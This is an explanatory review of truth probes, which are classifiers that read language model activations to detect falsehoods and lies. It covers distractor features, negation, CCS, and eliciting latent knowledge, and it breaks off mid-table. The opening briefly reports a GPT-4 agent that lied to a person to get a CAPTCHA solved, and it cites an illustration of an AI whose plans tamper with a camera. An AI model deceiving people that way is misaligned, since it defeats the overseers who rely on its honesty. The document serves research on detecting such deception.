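# Do truth probes find truth? Distractors, correlates and simulated beliefs in language model activations

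## What a truth probe is and how it can pick the wrong feature

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and predicts whether a statement is true. Language models sometimes produce falsehoods even though their other behavior suggests that they have the right information. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case, documented by OpenAI, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight. The agent had written in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. Researchers want probes that can detect such falsehoods when there are no notes to read.

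Truth probes are easy to train and often accurate on statements like the ones in their training data, but researchers disagree about what they detect. Some find a single direction in the model's internal state that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. Others find that a probe detects something that was merely correlated with truth in the training examples, or the views of whichever character is speaking.

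### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) centers its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers that each compute 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token of a statement, often the full stop. In models of this type, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation can contain information about the whole sentence. At one chosen layer, "The city of Paris is in France." is thus represented by a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

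A direction in that space is a fixed set of 4,096 weights. To find how far an activation x lies along a direction w, you multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results, which gives the dot product, w·x. Much research on the inner workings of language models rests on the idea that many features have a direction, and that activations lie further along it the more strongly the feature is present. Earlier researchers had looked for directions for concepts as specific as "basketball", and Marks and Tegmark ask whether truth has one. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold, and statements that score above the threshold count as true.

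### How researchers find the direction

Logistic regression needs statements already labeled true or false. The probe turns its score into a probability, p = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w in small steps until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0. In their simplest task, Poulis and colleagues train the probe on 1,116 statements about cities and countries and test it on another 478.

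The difference in means is a cruder method that uses the same labels but needs no optimization. It subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives the direction w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark found it about as accurate as logistic regression. Pushing activations along this direction also changed the model's output more than pushing them along the logistic regression direction, which is some evidence that the model uses it.

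Principal component analysis (PCA) finds, without labels, the direction along which the activations spread out the most, called the first principal component. If truth accounts for most of the spread, true and false statements end up at opposite ends. Marks and Tegmark saw a clear separation in the top two components, but they had built their datasets so that little except truth varied, with every sentence in a set sharing a template and a topic. PCA also doesn't identify which end is true. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, check the probe against some labeled examples and flip its sign if it does worse than chance. So even a label-free probe, meaning one trained without labels, usually relies on some labels to set its sign. A label-trained probe learns its direction from labels.

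Label-free methods generally work on contrast pairs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be right, and nobody has to label which. The researcher records the activation for each version, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". Without this step, the most conspicuous difference within each pair would be the final word. The usual recipe also rescales the activations by their standard deviation. PCA can then run on the difference between the two activations in each pair. Taking the difference cancels much of what the two texts share, such as the topic, but keeps truth and anything else that flips with the answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), another label-free method, also requires the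 probe's probabilities for the two versions to sum to one.

### Reading a probe's score

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Three true and three false statements make nine such pairs, so a probe that ranks seven of them correctly has an AUROC of 7/9, or 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC requires no threshold, which is convenient when a probe's scores all shift up or down on a new kind of text.

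An AUROC of 0.1 means that the probe ranks the false statement above the true one in nine pairs out of ten. This is as informative as 0.9, because reversing the probe's sign would turn one into the other. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for clinicians, treats a value below 0.5 as a sign that someone set the test to read in the wrong direction, and recommends correcting it. This is sound advice for a medical test because the outcomes are known. With a truth probe, the researcher fixes the sign on the training data, and a person who runs the probe on new statements of unknown truth cannot tell that the sign has reversed, so a probe with an AUROC near 0 would mislead them more than one at 0.5, which is no better than chance.

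This happened when Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and then applied them to negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated statements, although by layer 4 they were nearly perfect on the plain ones.

### Three things a truth probe might track

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told a model to speak as a staunch conspiracy theorist and asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The model answered in character that the government had faked the landing. In its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, the same model said that the landing was real. A probe that reads the in-character answer could reasonably report "false", because the claim is false and the model rejects it in its normal role.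 It could also report "true", because the character accepts the claim.

A probe could therefore detect whether the statement is true, whether the model treats it as true, or whether the speaker in the text believes it. The Moon example does not separate the first two, which requires a case where the model is mistaken. For example, a model might have learned the wrong date for a battle from faulty sources and give that date whenever it answers as itself.

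| Statement | Is it true? | Does the model take it to be true? | Does the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fact, stated by the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The Moon landing was staged", from the conspiracy theorist | No | No | Yes |
| The wrong date, stated by the assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
| The right date, from a character whom the prompt describes as sure of it | Yes | No | Yes |

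Typical training data contain few cases like those in the lower three rows. Marks and Tegmark use only statements whose truth value their models very likely know, which makes sense for studying how models represent truth rather than what they don't know. von Klinski and colleagues likewise discard every question that the assistant gets wrong. On such data, a probe for truth and a probe for the model's belief give identical answers, so accuracy can't distinguish them. The speaker's belief is easier to separate, but von Klinski and colleagues point out that existing probe training sets don't separate it either.

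Mallen and colleagues studied a related ambiguity in a controlled setting by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could be detecting either the correct answer or what the model is about to output, since the two coincide there. They differ on Bob's prompts when Bob's answer is wrong. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe's scores match the correct answers, and an AUROC of 0 means they match Bob's errors.

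Most people who build truth probes for safety reasons want the model's own view, especially when the model has information that people lack. If a person can check a claim directly, there is little need to consult the model's activations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named the problem of getting a model to report such information and gave its standard illustration. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond, and it picks plans by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. To predict the false picture correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that someone tampered with the camera.

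The obvious approach is to train a "reporter" on cases simple enough for humans to know the answers. A reporter is an extra component that reads the AI's internal computation and answers questions. Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The direct translator puts what the AI has inferred into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both answer every training question correctly, so the training loss cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for humans to spot. A label-trained probe is a very small reporter and has the same problem, because people supplied its labels.

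Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty, which means accurately reporting one's own beliefs. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This is a reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will find the right feature there.

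### A toy model with two features

How a probe goes wrong is easiest to see with only two features. Let every activation have the form

x = a·t·u + b·c·v + noise.

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is another feature, also +1 or −1, such as whether the sentence mentions a famous place. Each feature takes each value half the time. The directions u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, and the noise is equally large in every direction. The numbers a and b set how strongly t and c appear in the activations. In this example, a = 1 and b = 3, so the other feature is three times as strong as truth.

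The first principal component in PCA is the direction with the most variance, or spread. If t and c are uncorrelated, truth contributes a variance of a² = 1 along u and the other feature contributes b² = 9 along v, so the first component is v. The resulting probe scores each statement as 3c plus noise. This score carries no information about truth, so its AUROC for truth is 0.5. A mild correlation between the features hardly changes the direction. With a correlation of 0.2, the first component becomes roughly 0.07u + 0.997v. PCA would find u if truth were the stronger feature, but only because u would then have the most variance.

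Now give the researcher labels and let her use the difference in means. Write r for the correlation between t and c in the training data. Among true statements c averages r, and among false ones it averages −r. The two class means are then

μ⁺ = a·u + r·b·v and μ⁻ = −a·u − r·b·v,

and the probe is

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2a·u + 2r·b·v.

If r is exactly zero the probe points along u, as it should, however large b is. Labels do help. But suppose r = 0.2, which means that c matches t in 60% of the training statements. Then w = 2u + 1.2v, which still looks like mostly truth. The score that it gives to an activation, leaving out noise, is

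w·x = 2a²·t + 2r·b²·c = 2t + 3.6c.

The other feature now outweighs truth. Its strength b enters twice, first by widening the gap between the class means and again by enlarging the feature in each activation that the probe reads. If the relation between the features turns around at test time, so that c = −t, the score becomes

2(a² − r·b²)·t = 2(1 − 1.8)·t = −1.6t.

True statements get −1.6 and false ones get +1.6, so the probe's output is reversed. This happens whenever r·b² exceeds a², which here means r above 1/9. To exceed that threshold, c only has to match t in slightly more than five out of nine training statements.

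| Relation of c to truth at test time | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | AUROC without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches | 5.6 | −5.6 | 1 |
| Matches in 60% of cases, as in training | 5.6 or −1.6 | 1.6 or −5.6 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 5.6 or −1.6 | 1.6 or −5.6 | 0.75 |
| Always opposite | −1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

Only the last test exposes the problem. An AUROC of 0.84 on fresh statements from the same source would suggest a decent truth probe, and even 0.75 on a dataset where the features are unrelated might look like the usual drop in performance on new data.

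A label-free probe picks out prominent features, so it will pick a strong enough distractor even if that distractor has nothing to do with truth. A label-trained probe ignores features that are unrelated to truth in its training data, but how much it relies on the others depends on both their correlation with truth and their prominence. A strong feature that correlates weakly with truth can therefore distort the probe as much as a weak feature that correlates strongly.

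### How far the lesson extends to better-fitted probes

The calculation above is specific to the difference in means, and a more careful fit does better. Marks and Tegmark describe a correction that divides out the variance within each class, which turns the difference in means into linear discriminant analysis, a classical method. In the toy model, the strong feature varies a lot among statements with the same truth value, so the correction shrinks its weight. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the correction raises the threshold correlation for reversal from 1/9 to 2/3.

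Logistic regression can in principle do better still. If the noise is negligible and all four combinations of t and c occur in training, the direction u classifies every statement correctly and v does not, so a fully trained probe will learn u. In simulations with two features of this kind, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023) found that linear models relied on the stronger feature little more than an ideal classifier would, whereas networks with even one nonlinear layer favored it.

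Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that logistic regression's usual penalty on large weights favors strong features. The penalty falls more heavily on directions in which the data vary little, because a probe needs a large weight to use a feature there. In their simulation, a misleading feature is five times as strong as the real one and agrees with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples. As they add dimensions of pure noise and the number of these approaches the number of examples, the probe classifies most examples by the misleading feature and fits the exceptions using chance patterns in the noise. Accuracy on new data drops. Whitening, which rescales the activations beforehand so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the preference for strong features and restores most of the accuracy.

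The two findings are compatible, because Hermann and colleagues' simulations use 3,200 training examples whose inputs contain only the two features, with no added noise. Truth probes look more like the crowded case. Poulis and colleagues fit 4,096 weights to 1,116 statements about cities, with a penalty on large weights. It seems unwise to assume that logistic regression keeps such a probe from relying on a prominent correlate of truth.

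Their reversed probes also show a case where no choice of fitting method would have helped. The researchers compare two directions. A general one separates true from false in all sentences, and a polarity-dependent one does so in plain sentences but points the opposite way in negated ones. The two features always agree on plain sentences, so the training data had no sentence on which they disagree. This is the toy model with r = 1, where a probe should reverse on negated sentences wherever b² is larger than a². At layer 7 the polarity-dependent direction accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 0.1, and the probe is reversed. At layer 12 the two shares are about equal. In the middle layers the general direction has the larger share, and the probe also works on negated sentences. The shares correspond only loosely to b² and a², but the probe changes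 across layers in the order the arithmetic predicts. Marks and Tegmark add negated statements to the training set, which gives the probe sentences on which the two features disagree.

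## The case that models have a general truth direction

Researchers who believe in a general truth direction think that a capable enough model works out whether a statement is true, represents the result along the same direction regardless of topic or wording, and uses it to produce text. They accept that probes often learn the wrong feature. If a probe's answers reverse on negated sentences, they blame the narrow set of sentences it was trained on or the weakness of the model, and they expect a probe trained on better data or a stronger model to find the direction.

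### Transfer between unrelated topics

Marks and Tegmark tested this on LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In one of their datasets, every sentence places a city in a country. Another gives English meanings for Spanish words, and two more compare numbers written out in words, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." They also negated the statements in some datasets and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They tried to avoid confounders, which are features that correlate with truth in the training data. For example, they chose countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true more often than others.

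A direction that tracked only geography would not separate true from false Spanish translations. In the most striking result, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13B and 70B models, whether they used logistic regression, the difference in means or CCS. It is hard to think of a distractor that could produce this result, because the two sets share no topic and hardly any words.

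The 7B model did worse, perhaps because, under PCA, its number comparisons cluster by surface features such as whether the word "eighty" occurs. In the 13B model they separate by truth, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements do so in opposite directions. In the 70B model both sets separate along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent more abstract features as they grow, and that a mid-sized model may represent something less abstract than truth, such as "close association". That feature would correlate positively with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and negatively in their negations. Training on statements together with their opposites should cancel that correlation, and it did improve the probes' average accuracy on other datasets. In later tests, probes have mostly transferred between simple facts, though Poulis and colleagues found that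 transfer weakens when checking a statement takes several steps, such as counting.

### Truth and probable text

A language model learns to predict text, so its activations might reflect how probable a sentence is. After "The city of Paris is in", "France" is both the most likely country and the correct one. Across the Spanish translations, a statement's truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

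This link does not hold for negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model still ranks "France" first among countries, although it now makes the sentence false. The correlation between probability and truth is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark assembled 10,000 passages that make no factual claim and end in either the model's most likely token or its hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the plain translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. A probe that works on both plain and negated statements must therefore use something other than probability.

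This control does not rule out other properties the probe could be detecting. Every statement in the sets is simple and uncontroversial, so a probe that detected whether most people believe a statement would get the same scores, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe's accuracy shows that activations contain information about truth, but the model might never use it. To find where the model might use it, Marks and Tegmark gave it a few labeled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Then they went back to the Chicago prompt and swapped in the saved activations one at a time. Swaps at the last word of the statement and at its full stop moved the model's answer toward "TRUE".

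Next they took directions from their probes and added them to the activations at those positions. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, by the probe's own measure. The test statements were all Spanish translations, while the directions came from other datasets. Let D be the probability that the model answers "TRUE" minus the probability that it answers "FALSE". The size of the effect is

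(D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the push raises D for a false statement to 0.56. The effect is then 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the push raised D to 0.8, the normal value for true statements. The same measure works for true statements when the direction is subtracted.

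| Training data for the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
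| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities can thus make a model accept a wrong translation, as we would expect if the model had a general truth direction. The fourth row is harder to explain this way, because the direction for probable text classifies truth poorly yet closes 70% of the gap in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the strong link between truth and probability in the Spanish set contributes to this result, but they leave it unexplained. The experiments support the claim that models use something close to these directions, but they are weaker evidence that the directions represent truth.

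### Two directions for negated sentences

Marks and Tegmark had noticed that true and false sentences often separate along different lines depending on whether the sentences are negated. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler used this to explain why earlier probes failed on negation. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane spanned by the general and polarity-dependent directions, which Poulis and colleagues later compared across layers. Polarity means whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and the polarity-dependent direction tracks whether the sentence would be true without any "not". Bürger and colleagues found the same plane in LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-2-13B and Google's Gemma-7B.

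*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a compact recipe for computing both. Sort statements into four groups by truth and polarity, and average the activations in each. Then

t_A = true affirmative − false affirmative,

t_N = true negated − false negated.

The sum t_A + t_N points along the general direction because the polarity-dependent part has opposite signs in the two terms and cancels. The difference t_A − t_N points along the polarity-dependent direction.

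Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and the polarity-dependent feature is twice as strong as the general one. "Berlin is the capital of Germany." is true and affirmative, so its position is 1 along the general direction and 2 along the polarity-dependent one. "Berlin is not the capital of Germany." is false, so its position along the general direction is −1. Its position along the polarity-dependent direction is still 2, because the sentence would be true without the "not".

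Training only on affirmative sentences, using the difference in means, gives t_A = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). This probe scores the first sentence 2·1 + 4·2 = 10 and correctly classifies it as true. It scores the second 2·(−1) + 4·2 = 6, so it classifies a false sentence as true. Adding negated sentences to the training data gives a second direction, t_N = (1, −2) − (−1, 2) = (2, −4). The sum of t_A and t_N is (4, 0), which classifies both sentences correctly, scoring the first 4 and the second −4.

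| Sentence | True? | Position | Score on t_A | Score on t_A + t_N | Score on t_A − t_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Berlin is the capital of France. | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −4 | −16 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France. | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 4 | −16 |

The relative strength of the two features determines how badly the affirmative probe fails. If the general feature has strength a and the other has strength b, the cosine of the angle between t_A and t_N is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). t_A and t_N point in opposite directions when b is much larger, are at right angles when the strengths are equal, and line up when a is much larger. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in successive layers of LLaMA-2-13B. Poulis and colleagues argue from a similar shift in Llama-3.1-8B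 that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not the whole model.

Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on this analysis and trained it on simple labeled statements, both affirmative and negated. It classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. They then applied it to a more realistic set of 52 scenarios, in which a model receives some context and produces its own lies. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the detector was right in 95% of cases (± 2 points), against 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The detector's figure in the conference presentation is 93.8%.

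When a reader asked whether the general direction might be a blend of narrower features, Bürger replied that this cannot be ruled out, since nobody can test every change in the data. The detector's success on new topics, new kinds of statement and different final punctuation marks makes a blend less likely. A single axis also does not capture everything the model represents about truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, one axis computed without training a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.938, while a full linear probe reached 0.989.

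### Training on more than 40 datasets

Training sets can be too narrow in ways other than negation. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on LLaMA-2-7B-chat with a single dataset, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A logistic regression probe was 82% accurate on fresh TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%.

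They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three kinds of task absent from the training data. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference in means, compared with 65% for asking the model directly whether an answer was correct. With Mistral-7B, another open model, the difference in means reached 77%, about 13 points above the better of two simple baselines. With LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the advantage over asking the model was just over one point.

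Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The toy model with two features could explain this. There the difference in means gave w = 2a·u + 2r·b·v, where r is the correlation between truth and the other feature. If the training data pool many balanced datasets of equal size, r becomes the average of their correlations. If each correlation is 0.2 or −0.2, with the sign chosen at random, the average over 41 datasets will typically be about 0.2/√41, or 0.03, well below the 1/9 at which the toy probe could reverse. With only one dataset, extra examples would leave r at 0.2 or −0.2.

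Averaging across datasets does not remove a confounder that correlates with truth in the same direction in most of them. Authorship may be such a confounder, since Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write convincing wrong answers for several of the datasets, and the probe could pick up traces of who wrote an answer. This explanation would still have to account for the probe's success on test sets with wrong answers from other sources, such as existing multiple-choice options.

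Their "hyperplane", the boundary perpendicular to the probe's direction, is also less specific than a direction at one layer. The probe reads the outputs of selected attention heads, which are components within the layers, and joins the outputs from several layers into one long list of numbers. This scored at least three points higher than using whole-layer activations. The result is therefore better evidence for a shared linear signal somewhere in the model than for a single truth axis. Later work supports the lesson about variety. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that joint training recovered good performance even on kinds of lying that most of their narrower probes missed.

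### Stronger models and question answering

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to a different cause. They trained four kinds of probe, three linear and one a small neural network, on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, for six topics and eight models.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negated statements |
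|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues found that the choice of probe made little difference in the stronger models. They conclude that weak models lack a consistent truth direction and that a simple probe is enough to find one in strong models. They left Bürger and colleagues' detector out of their main experiments for this reason. If the affirmative and general directions converge as models improve, correcting for polarity has little benefit.

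Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as transfer, which is a low bar. Bao and colleagues also took activations from one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-dependent features about equally strong around that layer. If the two were equally strong, the affirmative probe in the Berlin example would score every negated sentence zero, so one would expect roughly what was found, with four topics above chance and two below. A deeper layer of the same model might have passed on all six. Part of the apparent effect of capability could therefore be an effect of layer. Under either explanation, the general feature can become strong enough for a plain probe to work.

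Bao and colleagues' other tests provide stronger evidence. To check that the direction came from the model and not from training the probes, they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. With the real weights, probes trained on single statements also transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or", although they did worse with "or" on several topics.

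The same probes worked on exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and on trivia questions from TriviaQA. On MMLU, they were generally better than probes trained on MMLU itself at ranking right answers above wrong ones. If probes mostly learned the quirks of their training data, the probes trained on MMLU should have done better.

Bao and colleagues tested how useful the signal is in practice by using the probe to filter answers to trivia questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% were correct. The probe rated 80% of the answers more likely true than false, and 64% of those were correct. By these figures, filtering removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so most of the wrong answers remained.

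### Why predicting text would produce a truth direction

Language models aren't pretrained to sort statements into true and false, so a general truth direction needs an explanation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

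The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labeled more than 70,000 mentions of events. They labeled about 2.1% of the mentions certainly false. When one mention in an article is false, the chance that another is also false is about 4.3%, roughly double the overall rate. This support is weaker than it seems, because labels of this type record whether an event happened according to the text. A mention can therefore count as false in an accurate sentence, such as "The attack did not take place." An article about canceled plans would contain many such mentions and could still be reliable.

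The more interesting part is a tiny artificial language, in which each text makes two claims. An example is "France's capital: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British." With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. Consider a model that has memorized all the facts but ignores the first claim. It can do no better than give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first claim can be nearly certain of the second answer when the first was right and spread its bets when it was wrong. If there are many possible answers, checking saves

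H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per text on average. That is a full bit when half the texts are false, but only 0.08 bits when 1% are. So the incentive is small in mostly accurate text, but it doesn't vanish.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer model checks a sentence. For example, in "The capital of France is Rome", the layer retrieves "Paris" from "France" and "Italy" from "Rome". It adds the retrieved vectors and subtracts the vectors for the input words, which gives Paris + Italy − France − Rome. If these four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the result has a squared length of 4. If the sentence says "Paris" instead of "Rome", the layer adds and subtracts the same two vectors, so the result is zero.

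At this stage the activations for true and false sentences differ in length. A linear probe cannot detect this difference, because the leftover vectors point in different directions for different false sentences. The model's next operation, normalization, rescales every activation to the same length, say 1. Suppose each activation also contains a fixed component of length 1. In a true sentence nothing else is left, so the component keeps its length. In a false sentence, a leftover vector of length 2 at right angles to the component makes the activation's length √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, and rescaling shrinks the component to 0.45. True and false sentences now differ along the direction of the fixed component, regardless of their subject. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, their one-layer model has no such direction at the answer token.

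In training runs with 1% false texts, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500, roughly when the model began to be less confident after reading a false first claim. When every training text was true, no truth direction emerged, as one would expect if it had no use there. Small models with a more standard design, trained on English sentences paired in the same way, went through the same two phases.

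A full-sized model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Pushing activations in the direction from false to true tended to make the correct answer more probable again, even with the false sentences still in the prompt. The researchers don't claim that a model of this size computes truth the way the toy model does, and they think their mechanism is probably one of several.

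### Truth of the statement or truthfulness of the text

This explanation also allows for a feature that tracks the reliability of the text rather than the truth of each statement, since information about the kind of text helps the model predict the next claim. In the artificial language, one variable decides whether both claims are right, so the first claim is true exactly when the text is reliable. But an unreliable text, such as a conspiracy website, can still mention that Paris is in France. In that case, a feature for the truth of the statement should register "true", while one for the reliability of the text should stay low.

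The model might also track whether a statement fits the level of truthfulness of the text around it. In Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism, the signal comes from comparing what the model retrieved with what appears in the text. If a larger model's predictions shift after a run of false claims, then "The Earth is flat" could match those predictions on the conspiracy website and produce the signal that a true statement would produce elsewhere. Probes trained on isolated sentences can't distinguish these features, because those sentences have no surrounding text to fit or clash with.

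Bao and colleagues have some evidence that the probes track the truth of the statement. They put five worked examples before some of the MMLU questions, and the last three examples had wrong answers. The probes did almost exactly as well as with five correct examples, so they seem to respond to the final answer rather than to the errors before it. However, AUROC alone would not reveal a change that lowered every score equally.

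Other results from the same probes suggest that they track whether a statement fits the accompanying text. The probes transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to summaries of news articles, where the "true" summary is the one faithful to the article. Most of these texts are accurate, so an answer or summary that is faithful to the text is usually also factually true. Faithfulness and factual truth differ in models trained to answer wrongly for one character, such as the Alice and Bob models built by Mallen and colleagues.

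## Whether logical consistency alone can single out truth

Labels come from people, so they only cover questions that people can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels. They were concerned that training can pull a model's output away from the truth. A model that learns to imitate human text picks up human misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may write falsehoods that the raters can't spot. Making the model larger won't solve this, because the problem is what training rewards. A probe trained on human labels could inherit the same errors.

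A label-free probe avoids this limit in principle. Researchers can turn a mathematical conjecture into a contrast pair without knowing whether it is true, so the training data can include even the hardest questions. But without labels, the method needs another criterion for identifying truth.

Burns and colleagues used the logic of negation, under which "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. A model that gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a 90% chance of being true should therefore give the "No" version 10%. They argued that few other features in a language model are likely to behave this way. The topic of a question, for instance, stays the same whichever answer follows it.

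### The loss that CCS minimizes

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe on contrast pairs, after the usual step of subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations. The probe gives each version a probability of being true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

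The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term, the confidence loss, is low only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The confidence loss would not work alone either, since a probe could minimize it by assigning every statement a probability of zero.

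| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times from random starting points and kept the version with the lowest loss. For each question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answered "Yes" if the result was above 0.5.

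Like PCA, CCS doesn't determine the probe's sign, meaning which of its two groups is the true one. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues chose the sign that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, but they also described a way to set it without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false too. The group that the probe assigns this combined statement to is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate such combinations.

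### The original results

The first tests covered six models and ten datasets. The questions asked, for example, whether a review was positive, what a passage was about, or which ending suited a short story. As a baseline, Burns and colleagues asked the model directly and took the answer to which it assigned the higher probability, with the threshold set so that each answer came up half the time. Logistic regression trained with labels served as a ceiling. One of the models, T0, had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so they left it out of the averages.

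| Model | Asking the model | CCS | PCA on the differences | Logistic regression with labels |
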